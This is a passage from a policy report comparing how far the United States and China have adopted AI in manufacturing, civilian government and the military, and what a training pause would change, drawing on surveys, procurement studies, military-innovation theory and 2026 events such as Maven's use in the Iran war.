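| New robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2025 (calculated) | About 29 | About 30 |

China has fewer robots than the United States relative to its manufacturing workforce. The International Federation of Robotics ranks the United States eighth in robot density and China 22nd, after a revision based on new Chinese government labor data. China's 2 million robots and its density of 166 per 10,000 workers imply about 120 million manufacturing workers, against roughly 12.7 million in the United States. On that basis, the two countries installed new robots at almost the same rate per worker in 2025, and China has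 been closing the gap more slowly than the totals suggest.

The total number of robots matters for how much a country can produce, for example in a war. Robot density, the number of robots per factory worker, is a better measure of how thoroughly its factories have automated. The United States has nearly twice as many robots per factory worker as China.

None of these numbers measures the use of current AI models. An industrial robot is usually an arm that repeats a programmed path, and it can weld or lift for years without AI. The Federation's totals do not separate such arms from robots that run an AI model and can adapt to a part in an unexpected position. China's industry ministry counts about 56,000 smart factories at the basic level, more than 9,000 at the advanced level, over 500 rated excellent and 15 at the top level. These grades give little information about which AI models the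 factories use.

AI requires digital equipment, which is now widespread in China. Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026) reports that 89.6 percent of major industrial firms had made digital upgrades by December 2025, led by carmakers, shipbuilders and electronics firms. But the research center that Ma and Wang cite found that only 69.5 percent of firms had digitized production, while 86.3 percent had digitized research and design.

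### Putting a model into a car plant

The United States and China both make cars on a large scale, and their car industries use many robots. Installing a current AI model in a car plant takes much the same work in Ohio as in Anhui. Checking welds is a convenient example, because robots already do the welding and a bad weld can endanger the driver.

In a car plant with ordinary automation, robots make several thousand spot welds on each body. Workers test a sample, and a narrow vision system may flag welds that look wrong. A large model could then diagnose the fault by comparing the flagged weld with the robot's electrical records, the maintenance history and the last shift's notes. It might suggest, for example, that one robot has a worn electrode.

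To get that far, engineers first have to connect the welding controllers, cameras and maintenance records, which often come from different suppliers and use different names for the same robot. They then need examples of welds that experienced inspectors have labeled good or bad. Next they test the model's suggestions on past faults, and ideally on a digital twin, a simulation of the line fed by its live data. Managers must also decide whether the system may only advise a technician, or may change a robot's settings or stop the line.

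The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *Industrial Intelligence Innovation Development Report* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. In its plan, a large model handles knowledge and reasoning, a digital twin supplies the accuracy that factories need, and an AI agent carries out decisions. The academy expects industry to build such systems in three to five years, so few Chinese factories can have them yet.

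Even a small error rate creates a lot of work at this scale. If a plant makes 1,000 cars a day with 4,000 welds each, and the system wrongly flags one good weld in 10,000, technicians get 400 false alarms a day. Checking them at two minutes each takes more than 13 hours. Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms without a better model by having the system take a second measurement before it raises an alarm. A frozen model might even suit the plant, because a car design stays in production for years.

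Chinese plants have some advantages in this work. China's car industry installed 38 percent more robots in 2025 than in 2024, while American installations fell by 1 percent. Engineers laying out a new line can also plan its data connections from the start. Older American plants may face the losses that McElheran and colleagues found when established factories adopted AI. American plants have a wider choice of models, since they can buy from the frontier laboratories or run a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines. But for weld diagnosis, accurate maintenance records probably matter more than a few months' difference between models.

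Neither country publishes the number of car plants that have completed such a project. The nearest Chinese evidence is Wei Min's report that AI inspection stations in Hefei have checked more than 3 million household appliances. iFlytek, Hefei's best-known AI company, has put its voice model into more than 60 million cars, but drivers use it as a voice assistant, and it doesn't make the factories more productive.

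### What adoption has yielded

Most American firms have noticed little effect from AI so far. In the Census Bureau's survey for the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. The 95.7 percent includes the large majority of firms that didn't use AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which also covered productivity, nine in ten executives in the four countries reported no effect on it over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

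Chinese companies report something similar. The consultancy Accenture surveyed 163 Chinese firms in 2025, and the main result is the title of Yicai's report, *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity*. Only 21 percent could expand AI beyond pilot projects. A year later, 88 percent of the firms that had run pilots had moved past them, up from 46 percent, but the share with a significant financial gain was still very low. Yicai's *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive* reports that Accenture mainly blamed a "token tax", apparently the cost of running the models. If so, China's low prices have not made AI cheap enough for firms that use it heavily.

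The Hefei office of the National Bureau of Statistics got a more hopeful result when it surveyed 200 local manufacturers of all sizes. Wei Min reports that 44 percent had cut costs with AI, by an average of 7.1 percent. If that average covers only the firms that saved money, the saving across all 200 was about 3.1 percent. But Hefei is a poor guide to the country, because the city spent more than 2.1 billion yuan on AI policies in 2021–25. The manufacturers may also have overstated their savings, since they were answering a government office about a technology the government promotes.

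Chinese officials also cite large gains in single tasks. Wang Weiming said that AI inspection was more than six times as efficient as human inspection. If inspectors make up 2 percent of a factory's workforce, a sixfold improvement would save five-sixths of their labor, or about 1.7 percent of the factory's total. Gains of this size are worth having, but a factory would need many of them before they showed in national statistics.

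PwC's *Global AI Performance Study China Report* (2026) finds that Chinese companies lead the world in "AI fitness" and are especially good at projects that cross industries. But PwC devised the index and advises companies on AI, and a high score is not evidence of higher output. JPMorganChase found in May 2026 that the productivity gains needed to justify American investment had not yet appeared in the economy as a whole. It expects the outcome to depend partly on whether AI helps services or manufacturing more. Health care accounts for nearly a fifth of American GDP, so a modest improvement in hospital administration could be worth more to the United States than a large one in car plants.

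### The leader in each kind of use

China has more industrial automation in total than the United States, and its lead is largest in electronics. The United States has more automation per manufacturing worker. A pause would barely affect this competition, because most robots don't depend on frontier models.

The evidence is too thin to say which country leads in using current AI models inside factories. The published adoption rate for China's larger manufacturers is about one in ten, and the Chinese government is pushing hard to raise it. American firms seldom use AI in production, but the Census figures don't show how American plants compare with Chinese plants of the same size.

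The United States is probably ahead in paid business use, especially in programming and office work. The strongest evidence is the revenue gap. About the same share of people in each country are consumer users, so China, with its larger population, has far more of them. This gives Chinese companies a larger home market but doesn't necessarily make Chinese workers more productive. Ding's theory makes an American lead among small firms plausible, but nobody has measured it.

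*Firm Data on AI* already surveys firms in other countries, and extending it to China would settle most of this question. Yotzov and colleagues, or a Chinese partner using their questionnaire, could ask the same kind of respondent in the US and China the same questions in the same months. The researchers would need to include firms with fewer than 20 employees and ask about each business function, as the Census Bureau has done. They should also check a sample of the answers against token bills and output per worker, and withhold individual firms' replies from local officials.

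## Who is ahead in government and military use

Government use of AI is harder to compare than business use. The United States publishes a list of its civilian agencies' AI uses, while China publishes guidelines, plans and news about individual cities. Both countries keep most military use secret.

### Federal agencies in the United States

Federal agencies outside defense and intelligence must report their AI uses to the White House budget office. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, five times as many as in 2023 and 69 percent more than in 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives almost the same total, but across 56 agencies and with growth of 105 percent since 2024. The growth rates differ because Government Executive uses a 2024 total of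 1,757, while the Brookings percentage implies about 2,130.

The total exaggerates how much agencies use AI. Brookings found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as separate uses, while others left them out. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, notes that agencies had retired about 9 percent of the uses on the list. Of the uses with a reported stage, nearly 60 percent were pilots or had not yet started. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the list, and small agencies averaged five uses each.

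Agencies also got their models almost free until recently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, had arranged for them to get Claude at $1 per user. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson 2026) reports that agencies now pay for the tokens they use, at a 40 percent discount. OpenAI made a similar change in September (Will 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Use at $1 is weak evidence that a tool is worth much, so the usage figures for 2027 should be more informative.

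An agency must also approve a system's security before staff can use it. The federal program FedRAMP vets cloud services, and the agency then grants its own authority to operate. Officials designed both procedures for software that seldom changes, and a major change can require a new assessment. GSA runs a shared platform, USAi, to spare agencies some of this work. A GSA official quoted in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (Bracken, 2026) said the platform saves them months.

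Approval doesn't always take that long. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 models were available to agencies by early August 2026, while they were still OpenAI's latest. Budgeting is slower, because agencies begin planning a year and a half before the fiscal year starts. Brookings warns that a pilot may be obsolete before an agency can expand it. A training pause would ease that problem, because an agency could budget for a model, approve it and still be using a current one three years later.

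Staff shortages would remain. Brookings found only 160 federal job listings since the start of 2025 for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. An Agriculture Department official said staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). These shortages matter because, in Ding's theory, adoption depends on having many people who can fit a technology to particular work.

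### What American agencies have gained

Use among office staff can be high. More than 70 percent of employees at the US Office of Personnel Management use language models, according to *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026). That figure doesn't show whether the agency processes federal employees' retirements any faster.

The most specific results come from Anthropic, which sells AI to government. Its *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local bodies use Claude and that use at federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. Utah gave Anthropic's programming tool to 34 developers, and 71 percent said they had saved at least 20 hours by the end of a four-week pilot, but that is only about 24 people estimating their own savings. Anthropic also describes a federal security team that used Claude Mythos to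 find and repair a dangerous flaw in about two days, a month after human testers had missed it. This is better evidence because the flaw was real, but Anthropic chooses which cases to publish.

The government's own auditors add little evidence about outcomes. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, rated its own use of AI as "foundational" or "developing" in all five areas it assessed, and it has yet to design measures of results (GAO (2026)). In a separate review, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO advised agencies to record what they learn from each purchase. In one example, reported in Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, the federal disaster agency could not share some AI-generated map data with state partners because its contract had not secured the rights.

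Agencies are also lax about risk. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the "high-impact" systems in operation lacked some of the required information on safeguards. A badly run system can set adoption back for years, and Brookings notes that a scandal over government automation helped bring down the Dutch cabinet.

### Chinese cities and ministries

Chinese local governments can install a model within weeks of its release. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by early February Shenzhen's Longgang district had put it on its own network to assist more than 20,000 civil servants, according to China Daily (2025). A US federal agency that needed months for security approval could not have moved that fast.

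At least 72 Chinese local governments had deployed DeepSeek by late March 2025, according to a Chinese think tank cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). That would be only about 2 percent of China's roughly 3,200 governments at county level or above, though the count was surely incomplete and is now old. Thome reports that they used it mostly for customer and business services.

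Evidence of results is even more limited in China than in the United States. Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* credits Longgang's 34 government AI applications with "significant results" but gives no figures. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) translated a list of 58 uses proposed by 16 city offices in Xiamen, including a credit database that combines records from agencies, businesses and banks. The list includes expected results, but it is a request for suppliers rather than a record of working systems.

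China Daily reported in March 2025 that installing a model like DeepSeek could cost millions of yuan, and that experts worried about false answers and the security of government data.

Beijing has since tried to coordinate this rapid adoption. The internet regulator's guidelines, translated in CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, encourage offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance, and predicting disasters and market swings. They also warn against indiscriminate adoption and urge lower-level governments to share the systems of higher ones. Sharing systems is close to what GSA is trying to do with USAi, and the guidelines' push for it suggests that Chinese cities had been paying for the same work many times over.

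China can probably install AI in government offices faster, since a city government can order its offices to use a model and run an open-weight one on its own machines. US government use is better documented, and US agencies can buy stronger models. But neither government has shown that AI has made its services much better or cheaper, so the evidence doesn't support calling either one the leader in civilian government use.

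### Horowitz on cost and organizational change

Two theories from political science can be used to judge the armed forces. One is adoption-capacity theory, which Michael Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) applies it to AI. He defines a military innovation as a major change in how a force organizes itself and fights, so buying a new machine doesn't count.

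Horowitz argues that the cost of an innovation and the organizational change it demands determine how fast it spreads and who benefits. Cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether commercial companies already make the technology. An innovation demands a lot of organizational change if it alters what a force sees as its main task or lowers the standing of its leading officers. Expensive innovations favor rich countries, while disruptive ones can hurt a leading military whose career paths are built around the old way of fighting.

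Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier. Britain's navy invented it in 1918, but it had the world's best battleships and saw aircraft mostly as spotters for their guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval warfare. Carrier operations were hard to copy even after everyone understood the idea. In 2018 Horowitz wrote that China's navy had worked on them for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

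The theory implies that a military will adopt some kinds of AI more easily than others. Software that searches drone video threatens nobody's career, so Horowitz expected the Pentagon to accept it fairly easily. Swarms of cheap drones would be harder to accept, because they could take money and prestige from the pilots who run an air force. He cites the American military's decision not to put the X-47B into production, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself.

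Horowitz thought that computing costs, mainly for training, might limit the best military AI to the richest countries. He wrote that a trained algorithm needs far less computing power to run. During a pause both countries would already have their trained models, so on his theory organizational change would matter more and money less. That conclusion needs some correction in 2026, because running modern models takes a great deal of compute, and the United States has far more of it than China.

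The theory is hard to apply because an organization's flexibility is hard to measure. When Horowitz also applied it to terrorist groups that adopted suicide bombing, he used a group's age to indicate its flexibility. Critics argued in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic forum, that size would be a better indicator. Scholars have no agreed way to score the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) either, so analysts can use the theory to decide what to look for but not to predict which force will adapt better.

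### *Engines of Power* and the electrification of armies

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, think even this approach is too narrow because it treats each military innovation separately. They argue, using electricity as a test case, that a general-purpose technology affects a military only after a long delay, through many small improvements and through the factories that supply the military.

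Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio, and guns that a ship's crew could fire all at once from a central trigger. The most important uses were in communications. Writers of the time had expected something more dramatic. In 1911, a magazine predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would destroy everything for hundreds of miles.

Adoption was slow even where the equipment worked. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, partly because captains at sea did not want orders from shore. Radar relied on a discovery from 1888 but became important only in the Second World War. Meanwhile, electricity had made mass production possible. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year.

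Ding and Dafoe infer that a military gains most from a technology when it can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. They compare Britain with Russia, whose army trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. Russian electric mines were good, but Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical company. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans captured about 100,000 men, Russian forces lacked signal equipment and people trained to encrypt messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders.

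To check whether Russia was simply backward, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which require a narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to Britain there, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some of them as good as any abroad. The comparison is useful but imperfect because those boats depended on German engines, so Russia's electrical weakness affected them too. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that they can't generalize much from one historical case.

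They expect AI to matter more in intelligence, logistics and communications than in autonomous weapons. If AI follows the timetable of electricity, counting from the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not come until the 2050s. They also doubt that commercial AI will quickly even out military power, one possibility Horowitz raised, because a weaker force still has to find engineers who can adapt it.

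If they are right, a pause of a few years would do little to change the military balance. Which country would gain over a longer period is less clear than Ding's view of the economy suggests. Their theory gives weight to a broad supply of AI engineers, where Ding thinks the United States is ahead, but also to improvements in factories, and China has by far the larger manufacturing base.

### Maven and the war with Iran

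American use of AI in war has advanced faster than the use of electricity did. In 2018, the Pentagon's Project Maven was an early-stage effort to automate the analysis of drone video. Maven is now a system, built by the software company Palantir, that helps staff find targets and plan strikes.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This is full adoption, since officers relied on Maven for ordinary work under pressure. It fits Horowitz's expectation that a tool for analyzing information would meet little resistance, and it is evidence against a delay until the 2050s, at least for this kind of use.

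A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work equally around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Planners could have checked many of the targets before the war, but at that rate they had little time to check whether anything had changed since.

One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek summarizes press accounts that cite American officials and blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

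The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

The proposed causes call for different remedies. If the target list was out of date, a better model might have repeated the error, and the remedy is to keep the records current. If officers ignored a warning, the failure was in command. If they trusted the software because it was usually right, the remedy is training and more time for each decision. None of these remedies requires a new frontier model, so the Pentagon could correct all three problems during a pause.

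A force that strikes faster also makes more mistakes. If records were wrong for one target in 200, a force that struck 20 targets a day would hit a wrong one about every ten days, while a force that struck 1,000 would hit five a day. The number of strikes therefore measures how far the American military has adopted AI, but not how much it has gained.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was using Anthropic's model Claude when the company asked for assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Brookings describes as a first for an American firm.

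In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

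The rest of the government kept buying Claude. GSA announced its new discount on the model in October, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Leicht and Singer observe that companies such as Anthropic are driving the government's adoption of advanced AI despite the conflict.

The dispute shows that a country's armed forces may not have access to its best models. The Pentagon can switch to other suppliers, and during a pause it would not have to worry that Anthropic would soon release a much better model. But switching takes time, because staff have to learn the new system and software built for the old one has to be adapted. A Chinese agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this problem, because the developer can't change or withdraw the agency's copy. Chinese companies are also less able to refuse the military.

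Outside targeting, the American military has spread AI widely among its staff. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, has almost 1.7 million users, according to a July 2026 Nextgov headline printed beside Robles (2026), *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*. That would be more than half of the department's about 3 million troops, civilian employees and contractors, though the figure may include people who tried the platform once.

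Drones will require more reorganization. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programs together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the target in a November 30 memo is for the command to start work by October 1, 2027. In Horowitz's terms this is sensible, because a separate command can promote officers for skill with drones. But the command doesn't exist yet, and the air force and navy may resist giving up money or people to it.

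### What is known about the People's Liberation Army

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) officially aims for "intelligentized" warfare, but outsiders have to infer its progress from contracts and from what Chinese officers write. In the CSET study *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) searched more than 66,000 military purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Common uses were analyzing intelligence, predicting equipment failures, and helping unmanned vehicles navigate and recognize targets. They estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

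A later CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. More than 1,500 organizations won at least one contract. Of the 338 that won two or more, nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. The two studies used different methods, so comparing their totals doesn't show how fast purchases grew.

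The mix of suppliers is an advantage for the PLA if Ding and Dafoe are right, because the military is drawing on a large civilian industry, which Russia's army could not do in 1914. But a contract notice shows only that a unit bought something. That could be a working system, an unused prototype or an ordinary program with "intelligent" in its name. Secret contracts, which probably cover the most important weapons, don't appear in public records.

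Chinese military writers are often less confident about the PLA's use of AI than foreign observers are. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews dozens of articles by Chinese defense experts, who complain that the PLA struggles to collect and manage useful military data, that its networks and sensors are inadequate, and that it lacks good ways to test AI before a battle. Many doubt that commanders could trust the systems. Some of the writers may have exaggerated to win research money, and the articles predate the spread of DeepSeek's models.

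Part of China's data problem is that it last fought a major war in 1979, so its models have to learn from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. Data from exercises may reflect what officers want their superiors to see.

The PLA also has difficulty with its command culture. For years, PLA newspapers have criticized the "five incapables", a slogan for commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, decide on a course of action, deploy their troops or handle surprises. Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army officer, collected many such complaints in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019).

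AI could reduce this weakness or make it worse. A system that proposes plans might help a commander who can't make good ones, and Horowitz notes that autocratic governments have a reason to prefer software to people they distrust. But a commander who can't judge a situation can't easily tell when the software's plan is wrong. If officers have to refer every unexpected case to their superiors, the PLA will also lose much of the speed that AI provides.

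A pause would give the PLA time to work on these obstacles, since better data, tests and training don't require a new frontier model, but the PLA would still lack combat experience to learn from.

### Why a training pause would not restrain military use

During a pause, the Pentagon could keep running Maven with its existing models. Most software for recognizing tanks or guiding drones is far smaller than a frontier model, so the US and China could both keep training it under a rule that restricted only increases in general capability.

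Rules on fine-tuning would be even harder to enforce in the armed forces than in civilian use. An army might want to train an existing general-purpose model on secret battle records, which neither government is likely to show to the other's inspectors. The two governments might therefore exempt military fine-tuning, which would weaken the pause, or ban it without any reliable way to detect cheating.

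On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

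The table compares a pause with the kind of rules under discussion in Geneva. The entries in the last column are guesses, because no text of those rules exists.

| Activity | Training pause | Autonomous weapons rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training a more capable general model | Stops | Continues |
| Training a small model to recognize vehicles | Continues | Continues, though the rules might limit its use |
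| An existing model that suggests targets to an officer | Continues | Probably continues |
| A drone that chooses and attacks a target by itself | Continues | Might face limits or a ban |
| Building more drones | Continues | Continues, unless the rules ban the type |

A country could accept either kind of agreement without the other. The understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions is closer to the Geneva talks than to a pause, but it does not specify how much a human must do. An officer who approves a target every 30 seconds is involved in the decision, but that level of involvement might not prevent another incident like the one in Minab.

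### Combat experience and drone production

The United States is ahead in the tested use of AI for intelligence and targeting. Its forces have used such systems in a large war and presumably kept records of what worked. Brookings also cites Wall Street Journal reports that the military used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. There is no public evidence that China has done anything similar.

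That experience might count for less against China. A larger opponent could jam communications, attack satellites and data centers, and fill the battlefield with decoys. The British navy's history with carriers also shows that a successful force can become attached to the first use it finds for a technology. Maven fits easily into a military built around expensive aircraft and missiles, so its success doesn't show that the United States would be equally good at using cheap drones.

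China's advantage is in making drones. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told Reuters in November 2025 that the US Army was acquiring about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million within two to three years. He said Russia and Ukraine were each making roughly 4 million a year, and China could probably make more than twice as many. Comparing one service's purchases with a country's capacity exaggerates the gap, but there is no serious dispute that China could build more drones than the United States.

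Having more drones can outweigh having better software. If one side launches 1,000 drones with a 45 percent hit rate and the other launches 3,000 with a 30 percent hit rate, the first scores 450 hits and the second 900. The side with better software would win at equal numbers, or if it used that software to find the other side's factories and launch sites early. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that AI might make quantity important again after decades in which militaries preferred a few excellent machines.

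Which side had the advantage would therefore depend heavily on how long a war lasted. In a war of a few days, both sides would fight mostly with the weapons they already had, and American experience in finding targets quickly could be decisive. Over many months, losses would use up those weapons, and the side with more factories would gain. Electricity similarly favored the side with more industry in the world wars, and American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft during the second.

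A pause would at first leave in place American forces' advantage in experience and Chinese factories' advantage in production. Over several years, the balance would depend on whether the United States could expand its drone industry faster than the PLA could improve its data, testing and command. There is some historical evidence that industry can move faster. Britain greatly increased aircraft production in four years, while China's navy needed two decades to learn to operate carriers. But Britain did so during a world war, and American drone makers have to expand in peacetime, partly with components from China.

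Several facts that would help show who is ahead are secret. The Pentagon has not published how often Maven's suggestions were wrong, how many its officers rejected, or how many strikes would have taken place without it. Outsiders don't know which systems Chinese combat units use every day, how those systems perform under jamming, or whether officers follow their advice in exercises. Each government may also overestimate the other, since both have reasons to hide failures and advertise success.
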